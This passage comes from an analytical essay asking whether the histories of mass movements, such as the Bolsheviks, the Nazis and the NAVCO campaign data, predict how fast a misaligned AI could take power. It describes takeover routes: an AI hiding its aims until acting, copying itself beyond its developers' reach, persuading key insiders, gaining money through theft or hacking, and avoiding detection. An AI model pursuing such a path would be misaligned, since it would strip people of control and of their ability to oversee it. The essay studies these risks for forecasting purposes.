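# Whether human political movements are the right reference class for the speed of an AI takeover

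## The comparison with human movements and the objection to it

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI disagree about whether AI systems could take power from people against their will, and about how long it would take if they did. One common way to estimate the speed is to look at how long people have needed to rise from obscurity to control of a state. Political and religious movements have usually needed years or decades, which suggests that an AI would need a long time too. The objection is that movements are slow because they have to win over a great many people, which an AI may not have to do.

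### What takeover time measures

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a system designed to make money on the stock market. If it loses money because it misjudged a share price, it is incompetent but not misaligned, because it had the goal its designers intended. Misaligned behaviour is more like an employee stealing from the company than giving a bad presentation. Some misaligned behaviour does not threaten anyone's hold on power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, cuts off one of two towns during certain storms. This does harm, but the system does not try to acquire more computers or stop engineers from removing it. The worry about takeover concerns systems that do try such things, since money, machines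 and influence are useful for almost any goal.

An AI takeover occurs when AI systems gain control over human affairs and people can no longer reverse it. Not every writer requires irreversibility. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) surveyed definitions of the related term "loss of control" and found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for recovery, while the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, describes a state with no clear way back. The 2026 edition of that assessment, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, links such scenarios to AI systems that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. The stricter definition suits a question about speed because it gives the takeover an endpoint. Carlsmith's test is whether people as a whole have lost power.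 Many rival AI systems could bring that about without any one of them dominating, just as chimpanzees are powerless in a world that no single human rules.

Takeover time is the time from an AI's first deliberate step toward control to the point where people can no longer reverse the takeover. Both ends are hard to observe. An AI might behave well for years after its release because an open bid for power would be too risky, a possibility that Carlsmith takes seriously. Those years do not count, because takeover time starts only when the AI acts to gain control, for example by copying itself to a computer outside its developer's reach. The takeover may also be complete before the AI has given anyone an order, if it has spread so many copies of itself that people could remove them only by shutting down the internet.

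The speed of a takeover is a different quantity from the speed at which AI capabilities improve, which the literature calls take-off. Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures take-off as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Assuming that AI reaches the second level by 2100, Davidson put the chance of this taking less than a year at about one in four, and less than three years at about one in two. These estimates predate today's AI systems, but their age matters less here than the fact that they cover only what AI could do, and not how long a system at a given level would need to gain control.

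Davidson separates growth in capabilities from growth in impact. With well-behaved AI, he expects impact to lag because workers, firms and regulators slow adoption. He estimates that it would take roughly ten years to go from using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%. With misaligned AI he expects the reverse, because human decisions limit the AI's influence only until it tries to disempower people, and its influence could then jump. So a takeover might take weeks even if capabilities had grown slowly over a decade, or it might take years, while the AI gained control of factories, even if capabilities had jumped within a month. The two speeds still affect each other. Fast capability growth leaves people less time to learn from early failures, and an AI that becomes more capable partway through a takeover may switch from a slow route to a quicker one.

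### Why people turn to history

No AI has ever taken over a country, so forecasters have no direct record to use. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the risks of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), addresses this gap with earlier cases, including Cortés in Mexico, the Bolsheviks' capture of telephone exchanges and railway stations in October 1917, and the East India Company's gradual move from trade into government. Humans are the only agents recorded as rising from little power to great power through persuasion and organisation. The most familiar cases are mass movements, organised efforts that seek power by winning the active support of many people.

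Writers usually cite such cases to prove that a rise of this kind is possible. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) treats Hitler, who used oratory and his audience's prejudices to take over a continent, as a lower bound on what a superintelligent persuader could do. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, adds Lenin and Bonaparte to the same argument. In its scenario, an AI could choose a human proxy, or more realistically several, put its effort behind whichever ones make progress, and help them take over a nation. The author expects an AI to have much quicker options and cites the dictators only to show that at least one route works.

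Concluding that an AI would need years to take power because Hitler did requires more than the fact that he succeeded. It assumes that human movements are a suitable reference class, the set of past cases treated as similar to the new one, and that the speed of those cases can serve as a base rate. Evidence of the least an AI could do doesn't establish the least time it would need. If an AI is at least as persuasive as Hitler and follows the same route, the time he took looks more like a maximum than a forecast, though not a firm maximum, since people might resist a machine harder than they resisted a politician. If the AI follows some other route, the time he took may be irrelevant.

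### The objection as an argument

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

- Premise 1: Movements take long mainly because they must recruit many people.
- Premise 2: An AI could gain control without mass recruitment, through key people, money or computer systems.
- Premise 3: No other necessary step on the AI's path is as slow as mass recruitment.
- Conclusion: The time that movements took does not predict takeover time.

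The reasoning depends on a rate-limiting step, the slowest necessary step in a process, which sets how long the whole process takes. Suppose a movement needs ten years to build up a membership and two more to take office and secure its position. Without the recruiting, it would need only two years. Now suppose that during those same ten years the movement was also waiting for an economic crisis, without which it could not have gained power. Removing the recruiting would still leave a total of twelve years, because the movement would have to wait ten years for the crisis anyway.

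The figures are invented, but they show that Premise 1 is a causal claim and needs a particular kind of historical evidence. Every mass movement recruited many people, but that doesn't show that recruitment made them slow. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* itself includes a case that suggests a different cause, since Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening. The paper replies that a clever enough agent can push a stable society into crisis, and that an AI could also keep failing until its chance came. The second point is a reason to think a takeover could succeed, but not that it would be quick.

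Premise 2 is where an AI is supposed to differ from a human agitator. Key people are the few who can grant or block control of an army, a government, a company or a computer system. The first target in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* is the head of an AI company, whose models write code that runs almost everywhere and whose chat services reach close to a billion people. The persuasion might not need to be extraordinary. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives the example of convincing someone that a long-time adviser is secretly working against them. That belief is odd but well short of madness, and it could change whose advice a leader listens to.

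Money and computer systems would be another substitute for followers. Carlsmith lists theft, investment and the sale of services as sources of funds, and hacking and the control of automated factories or weapons as sources of direct power. An AI could also pay people to work for it, and they wouldn't have to share its aims. Alexander's example is Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who became a multibillionaire after posting a design to an internet forum, though only because many strangers chose to adopt the currency. Carlsmith offers his list partly as a caution, since each item comes with obstacles and he thinks it is far from trivial to go from seeking power to getting it.

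Premise 3 covers everything the first two leave out, which makes it easy to overlook. An AI that doesn't need followers might still need new computer chips, from factories that cost billions of dollars to build, or new technology that requires laboratories and physical experiments. It might also face resistance from people who notice what it is doing, though writers disagree about whether society would react in time. If any of these is unavoidable and takes as long to deal with as building a movement, the AI saves little time by skipping the movement.

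### What the conclusion leaves open

If all three premises are true, one historical number is a poor guide to the speed of a takeover, but it does not follow that a takeover is likely. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He reached both figures without assuming that capabilities would grow rapidly. How probable a takeover is and how long it would last are separate questions, even if a slower takeover would give people more chances to stop it.

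The objection also doesn't show that a takeover would be fast. Premise 3 only compares the remaining steps with mass recruitment. If recruitment takes ten years, a path whose slowest step takes four years would satisfy the premise, but three four-year steps in a row would take twelve. The objection removes a reason for expecting a slow takeover, but expecting a fast one requires evidence about the steps an AI would actually have to take.

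### What difference the answer makes

The speed of a takeover matters because it determines how much time people have to respond. If a takeover lasts ten years, a legislature can hold hearings, pass a law and replace it with a better one if it fails. Carlsmith describes "warning shots", early cases in which weaker AI systems seek power and people manage to contain them, and he thinks serious incidents could lead to product recalls, regulation and even international agreements. If a takeover lasts six months, there is too little time for most of that, and people would have to rely on what they had prepared beforehand or on the few measures they can take at once, such as withdrawing a product.

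People would not have the whole period to respond, because the takeover would begin before anyone noticed it. If the first clear sign came two-thirds of the way through, a ten-year takeover would leave forty months for a response and a six-month one would leave two. People can also fail to make use of a long warning. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach consensus in the 1980s, and where the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

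If the objection is right, people might get fewer warning signs as well as less time. A movement has to show itself in order to recruit, whereas an AI that works through a handful of officials or a set of bank accounts has good reason to stay hidden. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an essay about AI systems that build public support for themselves, counters that people are much less alert to slow shifts in opinion than to open threats, so an AI's movement could grow in full view without alarming anyone.

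That essay is also the clearest statement of the view that movements are the right reference class. It concerns an AI that can shape beliefs on a large scale but cannot seize physical infrastructure without a serious risk of being shut down. Winning over a small group of company staff would not protect the AI, because the company might split and legislators, the public or foreign states could still intervene. It would need a large population that did not want it switched off. The author accepts that the argument holds only if AI stays at an intermediate level of capability for a long time.

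Others compare an AI takeover to coups and conquests. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) compares a sudden loss of control to the Chilean coup of September 1973, in which the armed forces overthrew a president whose party had increased its share of the vote six months earlier.

The remaining position is that no historical reference class fits. Alexander compares the gap between superintelligent AI and humans to the gap between humans and lions. Humans did not come to dominate lions by doing what lions do faster, and an observer could not have predicted how long it would take from the history of contests between lions. If the gap between AI and humans became that wide, the durations of coups would be as uninformative as those of political movements.

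## How to choose a reference class

Estimating the speed of an AI takeover from the history of political movements is reference-class forecasting. The forecaster gathers similar past cases, checks how they turned out, and uses the result as a first estimate for the new case before considering its details. The method has worked well in some fields, and people who apply it to AI often cite that success. The success supports their forecasts only if they choose the reference class well.

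### Kahneman's textbook

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision-making for Israeli high schools. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'* that after about a year of weekly meetings, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters. He then asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ran from one and a half to two and a half years. Next he asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox thought that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had all needed between seven and ten years, and he rated Kahneman's team as slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. By then the education ministry had lost interest, and no one ever used the book.

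Fox's written guess had been about two years, like everyone else's, although he knew the history of the other teams. They had all forecast from their own plan and progress, which Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later called the inside view. Forecasting from the record of similar cases is the outside view. The team had extrapolated from its first chapters, which were the easiest, and had not allowed for divorces, illnesses and slow bureaucracies. Nobody could have foreseen any particular one, but the other teams' completion times already included such delays.

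This story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Fox was working from memory, and an earlier telling, quoted in the online post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, gives the chance of failure as one half instead of 40%. Kahneman calls the forecast's accuracy a fluke. His more general argument for the method is that a properly chosen class gives forecasters a rough idea of the range to expect, and they then adjust for what is special about the new case.

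The story still counts against the objection to the movement comparison, because that objection is itself an inside view. People who make it go through the steps an AI would need and argue that none of them has to be slow, much as Kahneman's team went through its chapters. A plan to take control from humanity presumably has more ways to stall than a plan for a textbook, so someone who imagines each step going smoothly will probably underestimate how long the plan would take. This is a good reason to consult some record of past attempts, but we still have to decide which record to use.

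### One event, many classes

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem. The English logician John Venn described it in the nineteenth century in *The Logic of Chance*. Any person or event has an indefinite number of properties, and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Venn's example was the chance that John Smith, an Englishman of fifty with consumption (tuberculosis), would live to sixty-one. The estimate is much lower if it is based on figures for people with consumption than if it is based on figures for Englishmen of fifty.

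Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, proposed in 1949 that forecasters use the narrowest class for which they have reliable statistics. For Smith that would be Englishmen of fifty with consumption, if somebody has counted them. If people have counted only the two broader groups, Reichenbach saw no formal way to choose between them, and the only remedy was to collect data on the overlap. That advice fails for AI takeover because the narrowest class, completed takeovers by misaligned AI, has no members. Every class with data is much broader, and there are many: human bids for political power, seizures of power by insiders, large frauds, intrusions into computer networks, and the arrival of a more intelligent species.

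Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide our reasoning and decisions, not only the theory that probabilities are frequencies. He separates a metaphysical problem, which is to say which class gives an event its true probability, from an epistemological one. He thinks we can escape the metaphysical problem by treating probability as a relation between an event and a condition. Smith then has one chance of reaching sixty-one given that he is English and another given that he has consumption. Both can be correct, and there is no unconditional chance besides them. Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains, because an insurer still has to decide which of the two chances to use when setting Smith's premium.

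"An AI that had to build a mass movement would need years" and "an AI that could work through a few insiders might need much less" can both be true, because each estimate is conditional. People who cite one against the other disagree about which condition will hold. More data on how long movements took would make the first estimate more precise without settling that disagreement.

### The dispute over AI

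Writers on AI were already arguing about this in 2005. On a mailing list that year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wrote about the dangers of advanced AI, said that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, because the method needs past cases that are nearly identical and independent of one another. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) that looser comparisons can be useful too. He suggested the class of events that somebody had predicted while insisting that nothing like them had ever happened. This is a shrewd suggestion, because almost anyone can claim that their own case is special, as Kahneman's team could have done with their textbook.

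Yudkowsky's fuller account, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), starts with experiments in which the outside view is clearly more accurate. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had completed similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline, which would have been a better prediction than the one they made from their plans. Yudkowsky compares such cases to drawing balls from one barrel, because the next essay differs from past essays no more than those differ from each other, and roughly the same causes affect them all.

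Yudkowsky argues that forecasts about self-improving AI have no comparable set of past cases to draw on. One blogger had grouped them with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true by the blogger's count. Hanson had used four past jumps in the rate of growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and inferred that after the next one the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky offers another class, the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which would suggest that people who expect things to go on as before will look foolish. He calls this exchange "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class.

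In the discussion below the essay, Hanson answered that the two views lie on a continuum, and that concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" are abstractions with their own track records, which we should check before relying on them. Yudkowsky proposed a different check, which was to describe the past events without the label that groups them and see how much we can still infer from them about the new one. This works well for political movements. Without the label "rise to power", much of the record consists of years that people spent making speeches, enrolling members and waiting for a crisis. Those years are informative only if an AI would have to do the same.

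Yudkowsky's earlier dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) includes the example of a man who has always finished his Christmas shopping one day before Christmas. He should not conclude that he will finish writing a textbook one day before its deadline. His record may be long and accurate, but different things delay the two tasks. The character who defends the outside view reasonably replies that someone who has only seen humans sleep has little to go on when guessing how long a cat will sleep, but the human figure may still be the best guess. His opponent answers that engineers landed a spacecraft on the Moon without a record of previous landings, by calculating from parts they understood. Nobody understands the parts of an AI takeover that well, so a forecaster who rejects the comparison with political movements should be less certain about how long a takeover would take.

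Part of the disagreement is about terminology. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo lists the things he had heard people call an outside view, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. By his rough count, only a fifth of uses involved a reference class, yet all of them benefited from the good reputation reference classes had earned in forecasting research. He asks people to name the specific method they are using. He also distinguishes reference classes from analogies, which have fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, citing Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte to show how fast an AI could rise is an analogy.

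Some readers thought Kokotajlo went too far. One reviewer of his essay objected that people also misuse the word "truth", and that this is no reason to give it up. Another kept both terms to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms, without assuming that either is better. Kokotajlo stood by his stronger position. They all accept that a reference class is a good tool when there are many close cases. Kokotajlo's essay opens with an unnamed person who says we have to rely on the outside view because no one has seen an AI take-off. Kokotajlo replies that this is backwards, because the outside view would be far more effective if we had seen several.

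### An attempt with many classes

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) is the most thorough attempt to apply the method to AI risk. It collects reference classes for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction. Freitas-Groff knew the complaint about tennis but found it "informative but not all that damning". He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of their base rates suggests a reasonable range, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. He treats base rates as a starting point that other arguments should then adjust.

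His estimates for a fifty-year period, grouped by class, were as follows.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species wiped out by a newly arrived, more capable species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions that cause extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with a serious defect | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Incidents with existing AI systems, scaled up to eight billion deaths | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
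| Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. The method of averaging also matters. For the arrival of a more capable species, a geometric mean gives about 0.5% instead of 6.7%. Depending on such choices, the estimated chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the class of newly arrived species and the next most to the other proposed causes of extinction, but he says these weights are judgment calls.

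The base rate depends heavily on which species the reference class includes. About half of the species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out soon after humans reached them. If humans are the only case, the base rate of extinction is 50%. But other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of them has caused an extinction. Averaging over the eight species of great ape lowers the rate to 6.25%, and averaging over some 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.11%. Counting cases in which nothing happened is clearly right in principle, but gorillas never tried to dominate the planet, so it is doubtful that they count as failures. To include failures, a forecaster first has to define an attempt.

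Freitas-Groff's estimates can't be turned into a forecast of speed, because they cover how likely extinction was and how large a share of resources AI would control, but not how long a takeover would last. He assumes that a superhuman AI would move faster than humans did, and uses estimates of computing power to convert ten or fifty years of AI activity into a longer stretch of human history. He also has no reference class of political movements. The closest is governments and corporations, for which he measures how much they control but not how long they took to get it. His work is still useful here because it shows that several defensible reference classes for the same event can give answers that differ a thousandfold.

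### How forecasters have done on AI so far

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion in July. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more bullish than most, but the score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026.

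The best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and adjust it, and Todd's account of his own errors suggests that these misses don't discredit that method. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would continue or the older, slower one would return. His numbers often landed halfway between the two. This was another reference class problem, since either period could plausibly have been the relevant one. The base rate from the recent period would have worked well. His other mistake was to treat a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as equivalent to a rise from 2% to 4%, when the second is a doubling and corresponds to a rise from 10% to 20%.

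Other scorecards are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey whose median respondent expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. The actual score was 40.7%. The median was also close on most of the other tests, but was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which measures hacking skill. Detailed scenarios have instead predicted progress that was too fast. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop, is about as pure an inside view as anyone has published. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario depicted, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. Todd still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, so its error was smaller than the superforecasters', but like many plans,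 it expected things to happen sooner than they did.

Todd also mentions that most people correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. So forecasters did worst at predicting what AI systems can do and rather well at predicting how quickly a whole economy responds. Takeover time depends on both, but nobody knows how much on each. An AI that had to wait for millions of people to change their habits would be limited to the slower pace of economic change. If its progress depended mainly on its own abilities, the superforecasters' misses would be more relevant than the accurate economic forecast.

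### Four criteria

A reference class for takeover time should meet four criteria.

- It shares the new case's rate-limiting step.
- The forecaster defined it before looking at the outcomes.
- It includes failures.
- It has enough cases.

Requiring a shared rate-limiting step makes Yudkowsky's barrel more exact. Two cases can differ in many ways and still take about equally long if the same step holds both of them up. Suppose Kahneman's team had decided to translate a foreign textbook instead of writing one. If writing was what took the other teams seven years, their record would no longer have applied. If most of those years had gone on getting decisions out of the ministry, the record would have applied almost as well as before. The label "curriculum project" fits both situations, so it doesn't help to tell them apart, and the label "bid for power" has the same limitation.

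Defining the reference class in advance makes it harder to choose one for the answer it gives. Yudkowsky suspected that much of what people call the outside view is a selective search for a class that supports what they already believe. People will think of Cortés if they expect a fast takeover and the East India Company if they expect a slow one. A list that scholars compiled for an unrelated purpose is safer because they could not have fitted it to a view about AI.

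A reference class that leaves out failures has a success rate of 100%. Less obviously, it also makes taking power look faster than it is. If a movement has a 2% chance of taking power and a 10% chance of collapsing each year, one movement in six will eventually succeed, and the successful ones will take a little over eight years on average. If no movement ever collapsed, the average wait would be fifty years with the same 2% chance of success. Most of the movements that would have needed longer collapse first, so the eight-year average mainly reflects how long movements survive.

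This matters for an AI because it might be much harder to destroy than a political party. An AI with the same 2% chance of success each year and no risk of collapse would almost certainly succeed eventually, but it would take fifty years on average. The success rate of the famous cases would then be about right for the AI, but their durations would make its takeover look about six times faster than it would be. But people also remember a decades-long struggle that ended in a revolution better than a group of officers who took a palace overnight, so a list drawn up from memory may contain too many slow cases. Without the full list, we can't tell which distortion is larger.

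A reference class should have many cases, and they should share a rate-limiting step with the event being forecast. These requirements conflict because a forecaster who insists on a closer match has fewer cases to use. With only three cases, a single unusual one can move the average by years. The dictators whom writers on AI like to cite are few, all of them succeeded, and they came to mind because of how their stories ended. A full record of movements, including the forgotten ones, could fix all three problems. The comparison would then depend on whether an AI takeover would be limited by the same step that limited those movements.

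## How long mass movements take, and why

The best-known record of mass movements is the Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes dataset, or NAVCO. Its creators wanted to know whether unarmed resistance works better than armed revolt, so they had no reason to favour the view that an AI takeover would be fast or the view that it would be slow. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) introduced the first version, which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, including many that failed. That makes it better than a few famous dictators as a test of Premise 1, the claim that movements take long mainly because they must recruit many people.

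### What the campaign data measure

Stephan and Chenoweth define a campaign as a continuous series of observable tactics that serve a political objective. Unlike a riot, a campaign has recognisable leaders and often a name, and it may last days or years. Almost all of the 323 campaigns tried to overthrow a regime, drive out a foreign occupier or secede. The list omits social movements with other aims, such as the American civil rights movement. It also omits military coups, because Chenoweth and Stephan were interested in groups outside the state (*The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, 2011).

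In the 2008 article, a campaign counts as a success if it achieved its stated objective within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By this measure, 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. Chenoweth and Shay (2022), in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, compiled annual data on 389 movements between 1945 and 2013 and found that nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2001. Dahl et al. (2026), in *Only a moment in time*, found that the effect of mass mobilisation on transitions to democracy varies over time.

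Nonviolent campaigns are shorter and more successful than violent ones. An article that the political scientist Joshua Tucker quoted in *Washington Monthly* gives an average of nearly three years for a civil resistance campaign and three times as long for a violent one. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) puts the ratio of violent to nonviolent duration at about two and a half. A forecaster using these averages would expect an unarmed movement to take about three years and an armed one seven to nine.

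Campaign lengths vary widely around the averages. The longest campaign in the dataset that Chenoweth and Lewis (2013) describe in *The Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) Data Project Version 2.0*, by the Karens of Burma, covers 59 years. Williamson (2018) points out in *A long walk to freedom* that none of the protests that removed governments in Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2000 and 2005 lasted more than a few months. Stockholm University's *Nonviolent movements not only win — they win faster* reports a study of 381 campaigns by Ilker Kalin and colleagues, in which 30% of nonviolent campaigns and 9% of violent ones reached their goals within a year. Within three years, 51% of nonviolent campaigns and 13% of violent ones had succeeded.

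These durations leave out the early years of many movements. In the 2013 version of the dataset, a campaign begins when a series of coordinated actions with at least 1,000 participants takes place within a year of each other. It ends when it achieves its aims or its main events no longer draw 1,000 people. The African National Congress, which led the resistance to apartheid in South Africa, was founded in 1912 and spent its first forty years mostly on lobbying, so its first campaign in the data begins in 1952. Kalin suggests that activists may do better to build a broad base of support before they act in public. A movement that followed this advice might have a shorter recorded campaign even if it took just as long to win power.

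The data probably also make armed movements look slower than they are. Most of the violent cases come from a list of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so a revolt that won within days and killed few people would usually be missing.

### Size and speed

The data suggest that larger campaigns tend to be shorter, which we would not expect if recruiting many people were what made campaigns slow. Nonviolent campaigns are shorter than violent ones, and Chenoweth said in a 2013 talk (transcript on Amara) that they were on average four times as large. An article in the Diplomatic Courier, using data up to 2015, gives a ratio of about eleven, so the participation figures are evidently rough. Kalin and colleagues also found that campaigns with high participation tended to win sooner.

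This doesn't refute Premise 1, because much of the recruiting may have happened before the campaign officially began. Depending on many people can also slow a movement because they have to be organised as well as recruited. *With age comes wisdom*, a study of campaigns against governments, argues that a movement with diverse participants needs time to build trust, a shared identity and good ways of making decisions. In the Harvard Gazette's *Nonviolent resistance proves potent weapon*, Chenoweth said that organisers of successful strikes often spent months stockpiling food and raising funds.

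Armed groups are slow for other reasons. Williamson explains that rebel leaders vet and train their recruits and have to build relationships with local civilians. Because rebels are usually weaker than the state, they avoid direct battles and try to exhaust the government with years of sabotage and hit-and-run attacks. One rebel front in Chad fought for 24 years before it defeated the government in 1990. Vetting takes long because recruits have to be reliable, not because the group needs many of them. An AI looking for a few trustworthy accomplices could have the same difficulty.

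Nonviolent campaigns that succeed tend to do so early. In Williamson's model, about a quarter succeed in their first year, but by the tenth year the chance of success has fallen to around 10%. Participants lose heart, and soldiers who have seen their colleagues obey orders during one round of protests expect them to obey in the next. Of all nonviolent campaigns, 47% led to defections among the security forces, but of those with no defections in the first year, only 22% had any later.

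Defections seem to matter more than the size of the crowd. In Williamson's most conservative estimate, defections raised the chance of success by almost 14 percentage points. Having more than 100,000 participants raised it by nearly 6 points, an effect that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. So even in mass movements, a large following may help partly by influencing the much smaller number of people who carry out a government's orders.

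Nonviolent campaigns may also win quickly because people start them when a regime is already about to fall. Williamson tried to rule this out with a statistical technique that uses a country's fertility rate, which predicts whether a campaign will be violent. The results were broadly similar, but the estimate of how fast nonviolent campaigns lose their advantage was no longer statistically significant. If some regimes were already about to fall, the campaigns against them were short because the waiting happened before the campaigns began.

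The most famous number in this research is the 3.5% rule, the claim that no government has withstood a challenge from 3.5% of its population. The figure refers to the people present at a single peak event, not everyone who took part over the years, according to the Commons Library, an online library for activists. In the 2019 Harvard Gazette interview, Chenoweth said that reaching this share "guarantees" success. Chenoweth was more careful in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024), which reports that a movement in Bahrain failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most successful mass nonviolent movements, it adds, never reached 3.5%. In the United States, 3.5% would be about 11.5 million people, so anyone who treats the rule as a minimum could greatly overestimate how many followers a movement needs.

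### The Bolsheviks and the Nazis

Because the data start so late, evidence about the early years has to come from histories of particular movements. The Bolsheviks and the Nazis are a poor basis for an average because both are famous successes, but their records are detailed enough to show what took up the time.

The Bolsheviks began as a faction of the Russian Social Democratic party, which split in 1903. They grew to roughly 46,000 members by 1907, after the failed revolution of 1905, and then lost most of them to arrests and disillusionment. When the February Revolution overthrew the tsar in 1917, nearly fourteen years after the split, they had about 24,000 members by their own later count, and some estimates are lower. Their leader, Lenin, was in exile in Zurich, where he had told young socialists in January that his generation might not live to see the coming revolution.

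The Russian Revolution began in early 1917, when war losses and food shortages led to strikes and mutinies that brought down the tsar. The Bolsheviks had not planned these, but their party then grew quickly. Its membership doubled roughly every two months between the tsar's fall and October, reaching about 80,000 in April, 200,000 by August and perhaps 350,000 in October. On 10 October the party's central committee voted for an armed uprising, and on 25 October its supporters took control of the capital, Petrograd, when party members made up about 0.2% of the population. Securing power took much longer. The Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote for a national assembly that November, dissolved it in January 1918, and fought a civil war whose last large opposing army fled in November 1920.

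The Nazi party started in Munich in January 1919 as the German Workers' Party, and Hitler joined that September, when it had a few dozen members. It had about 55,000 by November 1923, when he tried to seize power in Munich and failed within a day. The authorities banned the party and jailed Hitler, who refounded it in February 1925. Membership was about 27,000 at the end of that year and had roughly tripled by the election of May 1928, but the party won only 2.6% of the vote, slightly less than the 3% won in December 1924 by a joint list that included Nazis.

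During the Depression, registered unemployment rose from 1.3 million in September 1929 to about 6 million in early 1932. The Nazis' share of the vote rose to 18.3% in September 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932, then fell to 33.1% that November, so they were losing voters shortly before they gained power. On 4 January 1933, a former chancellor, Franz von Papen, met Hitler to discuss a joint government. Papen and a few others persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor on 30 January, when the party had about 850,000 members. Fifty-two days later, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let the government make laws without parliament's consent. Hindenburg could still have dismissed Hitler until his own death in August 1934, so the takeover may have remained reversible for another sixteen months.

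The table dates consolidation to the end of the main fighting in the civil war and to the passage of the Enabling Act.

| Starting point | Time to seizure | Time to consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| Bolsheviks: party split, 1903 | 14 years | 17 years |
| Bolsheviks: fall of the tsar, February 1917 | 8 months | 3 years 8 months |
| Bolsheviks: vote for an uprising, October 1917 | 15 days | 3 years 1 month |
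| Nazis: founding, January 1919 | 14 years | 14 years |
| Nazis: refounding, February 1925 | 8 years | 8 years |
| Nazis: start of the Depression, October 1929 | 3 years 3 months | 3 years 5 months |
| Nazis: talks with Papen, January 1933 | 26 days | 11 weeks |

A takeover begins with the first deliberate step toward control. The Bolsheviks and the Nazis both wanted to replace the existing state from early on, so the longest figures are the fairest to compare with an AI takeover. Recruitment took up only part of that time. The Bolsheviks spent more than thirteen of their seventeen years waiting for a crisis they did not cause, eight months recruiting rapidly, and three years consolidating their power. The Nazis spent almost eleven years building a party before the Depression, and a little over three years gaining votes and members during it.

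Early organising still mattered. By 1917 the Bolsheviks had experienced organisers in the factories, and by 1929 the Nazis had local branches across Germany. Other parties went through the same crises without taking power. Success probably required both a crisis and an organisation, but the crisis took longer to arrive.

### The arithmetic of recruitment

A simple formula gives the time that recruitment would take on its own. Suppose a movement starts with N0 people and grows at a constant rate r, so that after t years it has N0 × e^(rt) members. If it needs N* members, the time it takes to reach that number is

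T = ln(N*/N0) / r

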